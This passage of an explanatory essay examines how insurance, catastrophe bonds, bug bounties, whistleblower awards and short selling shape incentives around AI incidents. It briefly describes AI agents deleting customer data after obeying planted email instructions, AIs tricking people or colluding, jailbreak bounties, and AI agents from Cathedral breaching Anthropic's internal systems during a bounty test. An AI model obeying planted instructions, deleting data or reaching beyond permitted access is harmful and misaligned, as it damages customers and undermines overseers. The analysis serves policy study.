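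A single developer would find it much harder to move an industry total. However, if the index counted insurers' claims, the new exclusions would lower it even if AI caused more damage. Someone would also have to decide which losses AI had caused. A commenter on Reti and Weil's article asked what would happen if an AI tricked a person into helping it, or if AIs from several laboratories worked together. An industry-wide trigger also gives each developer less reason to be careful, since a rival's accident could release the money.

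Reti and Weil suggest combining two triggers. A measured event would move the money into escrow, and a court would then have to find the developer liable before anyone received it. This would make a false payout harder, because someone would have to corrupt both steps, but it would also give investors two chances to prevent a payment they ought to make.

### Investors who also bet against technology shares

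Bond investors have no stake in AI safety until they buy the bond. They then lose money if a disaster occurs, so they have a reason to want the developer to be careful. The bet against technology shares that Reti and Weil suggest can reverse that incentive if the bet is large enough.

Suppose a fund buys $10 million of the bonds and expects that an AI disaster would lower technology share prices by 30%. The table shows what the fund would gain or lose with two bets against the shares, leaving out the coupon and the cost of the bet.

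| Outcome | Bond and a $20 million bet | Bond and a $50 million bet |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster | $0 | $0 |
| Shares fall 30%, but the bond is not triggered | +$6 million | +$15 million |
| Shares fall 30%, and investors lose the whole bond | −$4 million | +$5 million |

A bet of up to about $33 million is a hedge against losing the bond, and a larger bet makes the fund better off after a disaster. But even the fund with the $20 million bet would gain from an incident bad enough to frighten the stock market but not quite bad enough to trigger the bond. The fund would have a strong incentive to argue that the trigger's conditions had not been met.

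Few funds could cause an AI disaster, and a fund could bet against technology shares without buying the bond. More likely, a fund with an offsetting bet would put less pressure on the developer to improve safety. The fund would still want a higher coupon from a more dangerous developer, so the bond's price could encourage the developer to be careful even if the bond's owners were indifferent to an accident.

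A stake requirement for protection buyers would not affect this fund, which sells protection through the bond and holds no other contract on an incident. The bond's terms could instead require owners to disclose large bets that would pay off in a disaster. Disclosure would help the developer judge whether they would gain or lose overall from a disaster, but it might deter the hedge funds that Reti and Weil hope will buy the bonds.

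### Whether insured companies become safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to offset the carelessness that insurance can encourage. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance.

Insurers have enforced safety codes, inspected their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. CSIS adds that fire insurers founded the body behind many American fire codes, and that car insurers funded influential crash tests. But insurers have also charged too little in order to win customers, and have encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Trout acknowledges that both sides of the debate over whether insurance improves safety have mostly collected examples. These show that either result is possible, but not which is more common.

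Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, and it is discouraging. CSIS cites a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of improving security. Insurers asked for few precautions and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing ransom payments, they may also have helped finance the criminals.

AI insurers could repeat this if they reuse the same questionnaires. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) states that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. The article includes an interview with Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk. Some newer companies are trying a different approach. AIUC links its cover to an audit designed for AI agents. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business,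 2026) describes a start-up, Harbor, that wants to monitor its customers' agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would have a direct financial reason to stop the agent before it deleted anything.

Trout expects insurance to improve safety least for small losses and for accidents that harm a product's own users. Customers can abandon an agent that deletes their data, so its developer already has some reason to fix it. Insurance could help more with catastrophes that harm bystanders, who cannot take their business elsewhere. Trout thinks it has considerable potential to reduce this risk at the leading AI companies, but that the government would have to intervene.

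### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the damages a court might order. Insurance affects such a company differently because, even without insurance, the company would not have paid for most of the loss.

A hypothetical developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million of damage. It can install a $300,000 safeguard that halves this chance. The table shows how much the developer would save each year by installing it, depending on what the developer owns and whether it has insurance for the full $200 million. The premium equals the insurer's expected loss.

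| What the developer owns | No insurance | Insurer can check the safeguard | Insurer cannot check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $50,000 | $1 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

The wealthy developer would install the safeguard even without insurance, so insurance can only make it less careful, unless the insurer knows something about safety that the developer does not. The poorer developer would not install the safeguard without insurance, because it can lose no more than $10 million. Insurance makes the safeguard worthwhile by charging this developer for the risk of the other $190 million in losses, but only if the insurer checks that the safeguard is there.

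The poorer developer would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would have to pay $2 million a year to avoid an expected loss to itself of only $100,000. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require developers to have catastrophe bonds, and Trout favours compulsory insurance for catastrophes only. The leading developers can pay for many of their mistakes, as Anthropic's settlement shows, but none could be sure of paying for the largest disasters.

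Trout would prefer a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. If the members were AI developers, each would help pay for the others' accidents. A developer that would normally gain customers from a competitor's failure would also lose money from it, so the members would have some reason to inspect one another. But a flaw that several members shared could exhaust the mutual's funds just when they were needed.

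Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurance company that the developer owns and uses only to insure its own risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives. A developer insured by its own captive would satisfy any test for a stake, but nobody outside the developer would bear the risk or have a reason to check its safeguards.

How a stake is measured also matters for companies with few assets. A developer that owns $10 million and causes $200 million of damage can lose only $10 million, but legally owes the full amount. If a stake requirement capped its insurance cover at what it could lose, the victims would go without the other $190 million. To pay them in full, the cap would have to be based on what the developer owes.

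## Bounties, whistleblower awards and short selling

A stake requirement would exclude most people who are paid for information about companies' problems. Unlike an insurance customer, a security researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's AI agent usually has nothing to lose from it. Developers pay such researchers because outsiders notice things that staff have missed. Regulators reward informants, and some investors buy research on companies they want to bet against, for much the same reason.

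### What a bounty pays for

The policy Anthropic published in May 2026 for its main bounty programme covers flaws in the company's "infrastructure and code". Researchers must submit reproducible steps and a working demonstration of the attack. Only the first report of a flaw earns money, and several flaws with one underlying cause earn a single bounty. The policy excludes office break-ins, phishing of staff, attacks that overload a service, compromises that involve an insider, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

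Researchers may not tell anyone else about a flaw until Anthropic agrees in writing, and the policy sets no deadline for that agreement. Anthropic does set deadlines for disclosing flaws it finds itself. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

OpenAI offers the largest published awards. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT normally earns up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. Google offered up to $30,000 when it opened a programme for AI flaws in October 2025, and it too excluded jailbreaks.

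Some programmes pay for jailbreaks separately, usually by invitation. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many dangerous questions. It replaced that invite-only scheme with another in May 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) raised its award for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000.

The wiped database would fit best in the safety programme that OpenAI (2026) opened in March. It accepts cases in which an agent does something harmful, even if nobody has broken into anything. If the cause is text planted by an attacker, the attack has to work at least half the time. That keeps out flukes, but it also excludes an attack that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, which could still wipe ten databases in 10,000 attempts.

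### Paying for the flaw or for the damage

Bounty programmes pay people for demonstrating a weakness, whether or not it has hurt anyone. A researcher can make an AI agent delete dummy records in a test account, report the method and collect the bounty. Deleting a real customer's records would not increase the payment, and the researcher would lose the programme's legal protection.

A developer that wanted to hear about real incidents might instead pay $50,000 for each confirmed deletion. Take a researcher who can trigger one with an email, at a cost of $1,000, and who faces a 10% chance of detection and a $200,000 penalty. By the formula used earlier for saboteurs, the researcher would gain:

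(0.9 × $50,000) − $1,000 − (0.1 × $200,000) = $24,000

The researcher has no stake under either scheme, but the first creates no such motive. The motive depends on what the developer pays for.

Paying people to report flaws creates a smaller problem, because an engineer could plant a flaw and have a friend report it. The programme's operator can refuse to pay if it discovers that an insider was involved.

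Betting on an incident may also pay more than reporting the flaw that could cause it. The trader in the earlier example, who bought a million event contracts, expected to clear $250,000 from causing a deletion, which is more than OpenAI's highest award. A position limit makes bounties work better. If the exchange let each trader hold no more than $25,000 of contracts, an ordinary $30,000 bounty would be worth more than the bet, even to someone who could cause the deletion for free and never be caught. Anthropic's policy adds another safeguard by requiring researchers to test "for the sole purpose" of finding and reporting flaws, which should rule out holding a bet on the result.

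### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells security tools, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours while working under Anthropic's bounty programme. Former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral. 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Washington Post's coverage, says the agents got in through flaws in business software from other suppliers and reached salary details, meeting records and staff chats about advanced models.

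Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems (see also Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). It said they had first spent days failing to break into its own software, and never reached model weights or customers' conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger, breaking some of the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

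The rules leave room for this argument. A supplier's product that holds Anthropic's data may or may not count as Anthropic's "infrastructure". Researchers must go no further than they need to prove that a flaw exists, and must avoid reading messages or data they find. Yet a company will take a report more seriously if it shows how much an intruder could reach, and OpenAI pays extra for reports that show a flaw's impact. An AI agent can also open many files before a human decides whether one would have been enough to prove the flaw.

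Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but reserves the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether they have. The company with the flaw therefore judges the person who exposed it. An independent arbitrator would be fairer to both, especially when the finding is embarrassing. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for The Washington Post, thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His assessment supports Cathedral's view that the finding was important, but does not settle whether Cathedral looked at more data than it needed to.

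The bounty is unlikely to have been the main attraction for Cathedral. Anthropic's policy offers $100, at its discretion, for a flaw that another company has to fix, and 凤凰网科技 reports that investors had valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion. A security company can earn far more from a reputation for breaking into famous laboratories. On 2 November, a week after the dispute became public, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences. A rule about who may collect a bounty would not affect rewards of this kind.

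### Whistleblowers who took part

A whistleblower usually reports wrongdoing that has already happened, so an award scheme, unlike a bounty, cannot avoid paying for harm. It therefore needs rules for people who helped cause the harm.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known whistleblower award scheme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If original information leads to a case with more than $1 million in penalties, the informant receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. The largest award announced by 2023 was $279 million.

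The SEC does pay people who took part in the wrongdoing, because they often know the most. Its rules limit what they can gain:

- A person whom a court convicts of a crime connected with the case gets nothing.
- The SEC leaves out any penalty that the whistleblower has to pay, and any penalty on a company that rests mainly on conduct the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated.
- It can lower the percentage for involvement in the offence or for waiting unreasonably long to report it, though not below 10%.

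If a developer paid a $3 million penalty for falsely telling investors that its agent could not delete customers' records, an engineer who helped prepare the statement on a manager's orders could still receive $300,000 to $900,000 for reporting it. The manager who devised the plan would receive nothing for reporting it, because the $3 million would not count toward an award.

The rule about delay matters because the award grows with the penalty. If the engineer waited until the deception had become a $20 million case, the award would be between $2 million and $6 million. The SEC can set it near the bottom of that range, but even the minimum of 10% of $20 million is more than the maximum of 30% of $3 million. Fear that a colleague will report first is probably a stronger incentive to report early than the rule is.

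American tax law is more lenient toward informants who took part in the wrongdoing. In 2012 the Internal Revenue Service paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker who had gone to prison for helping a client evade tax. His information exposed a much larger scheme. The SEC pays nothing to an informant with a related conviction, which protects the reputation of its award program but may keep the best-informed accomplices silent.

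The SEC can pay only for information about securities violations, so a report of an AI failure qualifies if the developer misled investors about it, but not merely because the failure harmed a customer. Proposed laws on AI whistleblowers mostly offer protection from retaliation rather than awards. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would let workers seek reinstatement and back pay if an employer punished them for reporting AI dangers or violations, but it would not give them a share of any penalty. The bill went to a Senate committee and will lapse if this Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027.

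California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at leading developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but it offers no awards. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so even an award of 30% would be $300,000, which might not persuade an engineer with valuable shares in the developer to come forward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, proposed awards of 10% to 30%, but for reports of smuggled AI chips.

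### Fines that private enforcers collect

Robin Hanson, the economist who defended the Pentagon's forecasting market, has proposed on his blog Overcoming Bias that private enforcers take over much of the work of catching offenders. Under his "fine-insured bounties", the law sets a fine for each offence. Anyone may investigate, and the first to prove the case in court keeps the fine. Everyone must carry insurance that pays their fines, so the enforcer gets the money even if the offender has none.

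If the scheme were applied to AI, an enforcer who proved that a developer had hidden a deletion might collect $1 million from the developer's insurer. The reward would give enforcers a reason to look for bad behaviour. The insurer would have a stake in preventing it, so it would want to inspect the developer's records, charge more for poor practices, or refuse cover.

An enforcer can also profit by causing or faking an offence. In the 1750s the English authorities paid £40 for the conviction of a highway robber, and a gang led by Stephen MacDaniel lured young men into robberies to prosecute them for the reward. An enforcer today could email an AI agent a deletion instruction it was likely to obey, record the deletion and claim the fine. The enforcer could also forge the logs without involving the agent.

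The saboteur's formula also applies to someone who forges evidence. Suppose the forgery costs $20,000, the chance of exposure is 40% and the penalty is $1 million.

| Share of the $1 million fine paid to the enforcer | Expected payment | Expected gain from forgery |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $600,000 | $180,000 |
| 10% | $60,000 | −$360,000 |

Paying only part of the fine removes the profit from forgery, but an honest investigation that cost $150,000 would then lose money as well. A heavier penalty for false evidence may work better. In Hanson's system the enforcer would need an insurer too, and because the insurer would have to pay that penalty, it would have good reason to check the enforcer's methods.

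Letting enforcers keep fines can also deter too much, as William Landes and Richard Posner argued in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975). If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the law can set the fine at ten times the harm, so that the expected fine equals the harm. But when enforcers keep the fine, raising it attracts more enforcers. If they then catch three offenders in ten, the expected fine becomes three times the harm. Developers might respond by withdrawing agents that do more good than harm. Separating the enforcer's reward from the offender's fine would help here as well.

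### The hackers who sold a short seller their research

In 2016 a small security company, MedSec, found flaws in pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets against companies and publishes its reasons. Most researchers would have told the manufacturer first. Muddy Waters paid MedSec a fee and a share of the profit from selling St. Jude's shares short.

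Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August. The firm warned that an attacker could make the devices malfunction or drain their batteries, but withheld the technical details. St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% during the day and closed about 5% lower. Abbott Laboratories had agreed to buy the company for $25 billion, so that deal was at risk as well as St. Jude's reputation.

MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, argued that St. Jude had neglected security for years and would have dismissed a private warning. St. Jude called the report false and sued. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested one of the claims and found that the evidence did not show that the device had crashed, because a normally working device could produce the same error messages. Security consultants hired by Muddy Waters supported the report's main findings.

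The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) largely settled the matter in January 2017, when it confirmed that someone could hack an implanted device through the patient's home transmitter, then drain the battery or deliver inappropriate shocks. It knew of no patient harmed by such an attack, and it advised people to keep using the transmitter, for which St. Jude had a software fix ready. In April the FDA criticised the company for not properly considering a security assessment the company had commissioned in 2014. In August the agency approved new software for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States.

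MedSec was therefore right that the devices were unsafe, and St. Jude had received a warning two years before Muddy Waters published its report. But patients waited four and a half months after the report for the first fix. A bounty hunter gets paid for helping the manufacturer fix a flaw, whereas MedSec's income depended on how far St. Jude's shares fell. MedSec gained from publicity before a fix was available, and would have gained from exaggeration if investors had believed it.

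Muddy Waters at least published under its own name and disclosed its bet. *Short and Distort*, by Joshua Mitts, the law professor who later searched Polymarket's records, examines 1,720 pseudonymous articles attacking companies. Share prices typically fell after these articles and then recovered sharply, which suggests that many of the claims were misleading. Authors who lose credibility can switch to a new pseudonym.

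### Trading before a breach becomes public

Some traders profit from security failures without publishing anything. Mitts and Eric Talley looked for them in *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (2019) by examining put options, the kind of contract the Dortmund bomber bought, in the period before American public companies announced data breaches. They compared each breached company with similar companies that had no breach, so that a market-wide change would not look like advance knowledge.

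The method compares the change at each breached company with the change at its match. If the number of outstanding options rose from 1,000 to 1,500 at the breached company and from 1,000 to 1,100 at its match, the unexplained increase would be 400. Mitts and Talley found that both the number of outstanding options and trading volume rose significantly more at the breached companies. The result held when they matched the companies in other ways.

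This is good evidence that some traders knew what was coming, but it doesn't show who they were. They might have been the hackers, employees, or people who bought the information from either group. Hacked companies may also have other troubles that attract pessimistic investors, and matching on size and industry would not fully control for these.

Mitts and Talley consider this trading more worrying than most informed trading because the profits can encourage people to find and exploit weaknesses. They also argue that current securities and computer fraud laws are poorly suited to it. Although a hacker who breaks into a company commits a crime, a researcher who buys a device, finds a flaw in it and bets against its maker may have deceived nobody and entered no one else's system.

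A stake does not guarantee good conduct here either. In August 2017 Jun Ying, an executive at the credit agency Equifax, worked out that the company had suffered a breach it had not yet announced. His stake in Equifax gave him a reason to sell, so he exercised his share options and sold the shares for more than $950,000, avoiding a loss of about $117,000. He later went to prison for insider trading.

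### Which rules would replace a test for a stake

A stake requirement would affect the four kinds of payment differently. The last column gives a rule aimed more directly at the danger in each.

| Payment | Who could still collect | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Mainly customers who use the product | Pay for flaws shown on a test account, and refuse insiders |
| Whistleblower award | Employees and customers whom the failure would hurt | Pay nothing on penalties for conduct the informant planned |
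| Fine-insured bounty | Victims, but not professional enforcers | Pay nothing for an offence the enforcer provoked, and fine forgers |
| Short sale | Investors hedging shares or similar risks they already hold | Bar people who caused the failure or stole the information, and make large positions public |

A stake requirement would remove nearly all the benefit of bounties and prevent very little harm, since a well-designed programme already pays the same whether or not a customer suffers. It would also select whistleblowers almost at random. An employee with shares in the developer would qualify despite having a financial reason to stay silent, while a former contractor with nothing to lose would not.

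Short selling is harder to control through eligibility rules. A developer can refuse a bounty and the SEC can refuse an award, but nobody has to approve a short seller's profit. The European Union's short selling regulation, which also contains the ban on naked credit default swaps, lets people without a stake short a company's shares if they borrow the shares or arrange to do so, and publicly disclose their net position once it reaches 0.5% of the company's shares. Muddy Waters could have met those conditions. A rule for security research could go further by requiring anyone who sells information about a flaw to an investor to tell the manufacturer first, with a short deadline like the 30 days Anthropic now allows for serious flaws. Under that rule, MedSec could still have sold its research if St. Jude had done nothing, and patients might have had their fix sooner.

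## Whether a stake requirement stops incidents being hidden

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's records and only the developer's logs show that the agent did it. The customer can see that the records are gone but not why. The developer can admit the fault, or blame the customer's storage and hope nobody checks.

### When hiding pays

Call the cost of admitting the incident D. It includes what the developer would owe, the profit it would lose as customers left, and the rise in its insurance premiums. If the developer admits the incident, its insurer pays I towards that cost. If it keeps quiet, there is a chance r that someone exposes the incident anyway. The developer then bears D, gets nothing from the insurer it failed to tell, and suffers a penalty K, which includes fines and the extra damage to its reputation from having lied. On average, hiding pays if:

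(1 − r)D > I + rK

The left side is the cost the developer can expect to avoid, and the right side is the payout it gives up plus the expected penalty for concealment.

Suppose the developer would owe $50,000, lose $900,000 in profit and pay $50,000 more in premiums, so D is $1 million. Its insurer would pay $25,000, the chance of exposure is 20%, and the penalty is $1 million. By hiding the deletion, the developer avoids an expected $800,000 in losses. It gives up the $25,000 insurance payment and faces an expected penalty of $200,000, so hiding leaves it $575,000 better off on average. Hiding would stop being profitable if the chance of exposure rose to about 49%, or the penalty to about $3.9 million.

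A stake requirement does not reduce what a developer gains by hiding an incident. The developer meets the requirement because an incident would cost it money, but most of that cost arises only if people find out, so the prospect of losing money gives it a reason to hide incidents as well as to avoid causing them.

The rule could even make hiding more attractive by reducing r. A trader who holds $1 million of protection against a deletion has good reason to pay an investigator to prove that one happened. If such traders raised the chance of exposure from 20% to 50%, the developer in the example would do better to confess. A stake requirement would exclude those traders and leave the investigation to the customer. The traders might also invent deletions, so their help would be most useful where someone could check their evidence.

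### Traders who are paid if nobody finds out

A trader who sells one million of the $1 contracts at 5 cents each receives $50,000, and owes $1 million if the settlement source records a deletion but nothing if a deletion goes unrecorded. Investors in a catastrophe bond also gain if nobody establishes that a disaster met the bond's terms.

An employee who bets against an incident can have a stronger reason to hide one than the possible profit suggests. Suppose an engineer at the developer pays $23,750 for 25,000 "no" contracts, which pay $1 each if nobody records a deletion by the end of the year. The engineer can make at most $1,250, but if they then find a deletion in the logs, reporting it would forfeit the whole $25,000.

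The table shows who gains from silence, and whom a stake requirement would keep out.

| Party | What silence is worth | Excluded by a stake requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Avoids liability, lost sales and higher premiums | No, it has a stake |
| Customer | Its own clients do not learn that it lost their data | No, it has a stake |
| Protection seller or bond investor | Keeps the premium or gets the principal back | No, the rule binds buyers only |
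| Employee with "no" contracts | Collects the payout | No, the employee is selling protection |
| Outsider who bought protection | Nothing, and loses the payout | Yes |

The only party excluded is the one that wants the incident exposed.

A control test does better here if it covers both sides of the trade, as Kalshi's does, because it would stop the engineer from buying either "yes" or "no". The listing ban that Macey and Enriques propose also covers contracts that tempt people to influence how an event is described or settled. But neither approach would affect the developer's own reasons for silence, which exist even if nobody trades.

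### What a company has to tell its insurer

An insured company has a reason to report its losses, because it cannot collect on them otherwise. Standard American liability policies also require it to report an accident that may lead to a claim, even if nobody has sued yet.

In Britain, the Insurance Act 2015 also requires a business to give its insurer a "fair presentation of the risk" whenever it buys or renews a policy. It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to prompt a careful insurer to ask questions. What it ought to know includes anything that a reasonable search would have revealed. A developer that blamed a March deletion on the customer's storage would probably have to tell its insurer the real cause when it renewed its policy in January.

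If the developer deliberately or recklessly fails to tell the insurer about the deletion, the insurer can cancel the policy from the start, refuse every claim and keep the premium. If the failure was innocent or careless, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known. Suppose it charged $20,000 but would have charged $40,000. It can then pay half of any claim, so a $1 million loss brings the developer $500,000.

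These penalties work only if the developer later makes a claim and the insurer discovers the deletion. The developer also owes this duty only to the insurer, which has no general obligation to tell regulators or the developer's other customers.

The price of insurance can also discourage reporting. Suppose a deletion costs a customer $60,000 and its policy has a $50,000 deductible. A claim would pay $10,000, but if the insurer then charged an extra $5,000 a year for three years, the customer would lose $5,000 by claiming. The deductible gives the customer a reason to keep backups, but it also discourages it from reporting small deletions, which insurers need to know about to estimate how often a large one will happen. An insurer could ask customers to report small losses and promise not to raise their premiums for doing so, although it would have to resist using what it learned to charge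 them more.

### What hacked companies tell their insurers

Cyber insurance shows how companies behave when a report could hurt them. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with hacked companies. They spoke to 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers. They took notes instead of recording, because recording made people uncomfortable, and later sent everyone a summary to check and correct.

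When customers sue a hacked company, an American court can order the company to hand over documents about the breach. Communications made to obtain legal advice are usually exempt, so lawyers take charge of the investigation, hire the technical experts themselves and limit what they write down. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to produce one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

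Insurers almost never saw anything in writing. Lawyers usually briefed them by phone, and an insurance broker described presentations at which lawyers would not let insurers photograph the slides. The lawyers mainly feared that sharing a document would end its legal protection. Some also worried that the insurer would use it to refuse the claim or raise the premium, two of the costs a policyholder can avoid by hiding an incident.

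The insurers had their own reasons to accept this. Their policies also covered the cost of lawsuits, so a damaging report could cost them as much as it cost the customer. Some also feared losing business if they demanded more. So even an insurer that wants to learn about risk may prefer that nobody writes down what went wrong.

Pressure sometimes led to disclosure. One lawyer recalled a foreign insurer that refused to pay until it saw the report, and got it. Another insurer waited until it had paid and then invited customers to talk freely, but they often remained guarded. These two anecdotes are weak evidence, but they suggest that an AI insurer should make payment conditional on access to the logs. Lawyers also treated regulators differently depending on the likely consequences of not cooperating. One always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission, because clients had to deal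 with it on other matters. Many saw little point in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, which they thought would either lack the staff to prosecute or punish the company regardless.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) adds data on commercial relationships and a workshop to check the findings. But it also relies on 69 interviews, and three of the four researchers worked on both papers, so it is not independent confirmation.

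The hacked companies and their insurers would all have met a stake requirement. An AI developer could easily copy their routine. If its lawyers told engineers to explain a deletion only by phone, insurers, incident databases and exchanges would have no document to use.

### An outbreak that nobody has counted

An event can also go unrecorded because nobody measures it. In 2017 the World Bank arranged $320 million of bonds and $105 million of similar contracts to raise money for poor countries in a pandemic. Donors paid the premiums. Investors would lose money if an outbreak met several conditions, including how many people died and how fast the disease spread (World Bank, 2017).

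The World Bank designed a set of bonds for epidemics that spread across several countries. By December 2018, an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had killed enough people to meet one of the conditions for a payout, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*. But the disease also had to cause at least 20 deaths in a second country, and Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, count four deaths in Uganda. A separate cash fund did help, but the bonds paid nothing, even though nobody had hidden the outbreak.

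The coronavirus showed how much a payout could depend on official figures. On 27 February 2020, Iran reported 26 deaths, which would have met the condition about a second country, but the contract counted only deaths reported by the World Health Organization. By 2 March, traders had recognised the disaster, and some were offering as little as 5 cents on the dollar for the riskier bonds. Yet the first official calculation, in April, found that no payout was due, because cases were not growing fast enough in the countries that counted. A second calculation released $195.84 million on 17 April, more than six weeks after those offers.

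The bonds also required at least 20% of cases to be confirmed, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *Pandemic bonds* (2021). If 1,000 people fell ill, laboratories would have to confirm at least 200 cases. An equally large outbreak in a place where laboratories could confirm only 150 would not meet the condition. Madhav and colleagues call it "a cruel irony" that the places most in need of the money may have the fewest laboratories.

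A government has a large stake in its people's health, and a possible payout gives it a reason to look for cases of disease. Madhav and colleagues think a government is more likely to do this than to let a disease spread so it can collect. But they doubt that the usual payouts are large enough to fund good surveillance, and they point out that reporting an outbreak can lead other countries to restrict trade. A government may therefore have the same reason as the developer to keep quiet, which is that it would lose more by admitting the event than it would gain from the payout.

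In an AI contract, proof of cause could serve the same purpose as a laboratory test. If the contract paid only when the developer's logs showed that the agent deleted the data, the developer could prevent a payout by losing the logs. Customers with poor records of their own would suffer most. The contract could instead rely on the cloud provider's record of which account gave the command, because the developer would find that record harder to alter.

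### Do people without a stake expose what insiders hide?

Corporate fraud offers the best evidence on this, because researchers have studied who uncovers it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, read the history of every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to see who brought it to light.

Investors have an obvious stake in exposing fraud because they lose money from it, but they were not among its main detectors, and neither were auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. In an early version of the paper by Dyck and colleagues, employees detected 19% of cases, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%. In a later version, described by the Whistleblowers Blog (2010), employees came first with 17% and short sellers second with 14.5%. Dyck and colleagues also report that before the law changed in 2002, people whose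 job was to look for fraud found only 35% of it.

The figures do not show that people without a stake detect fraud best. Many employees exposed fraud even though they had jobs, and often shares, to lose. They had access to information that most investors lacked. People who expose fraud against the US government can also claim a share of what it recovers, and Dyck and colleagues found that this encouraged detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits. Those rewards do not depend on whether the fraud hurt the person who reports it.

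The short sellers' share is less certain than the employees'. The researchers looked for unusually large short positions before a fraud emerged (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010). Such a position suggests that somebody suspected the fraud, but not that the short seller told anyone. The study also covers only frauds that came to light. If short sellers mostly find frauds that would have emerged anyway, their share overstates how much fraud they help expose.

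Later research is more favourable to short sellers. Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou reported in 2010 that short positions began to build about 19 months before the public learned that a company had misstated its accounts, and that misconduct came to light sooner where short selling was heavier. Short sellers may have been drawn to the most obvious cases, but an American experiment helps with that problem. From 2005 to 2007, regulators lifted a restriction on short selling for about a third of the companies in a large share index, chosen almost at random. Vivian Fang, Allen Huang and Karpoff found that these companies manipulated their reported profits less during the experiment and were more likely to be caught for frauds they had already begun.

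This is close to the reverse of a stake requirement, since it made betting against a company easier for people who had nothing to lose from its failure. The result therefore suggests that a stake requirement for short sellers would let more fraud go undetected. It is not conclusive, because many researchers have used the same experiment to look for different effects, and Davidson Heath and colleagues have warned that some of the findings are probably due to chance.

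Short sellers would be less useful for finding deleted records. They can check a company's published accounts against its warehouses and customers, but the evidence of what an agent did may exist only in private logs. A deletion costing $1 million would also barely move a large developer's share price. Employees and customers are more likely to know about a deletion, so whistleblower awards and protection from retaliation would be more useful than another group of traders.

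### Laws that require a report

The law can deal directly with hiding by making companies report incidents and punishing those that don't. The table shows three such laws. The EU law appears twice because it has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
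| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | Set by each member state |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
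| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

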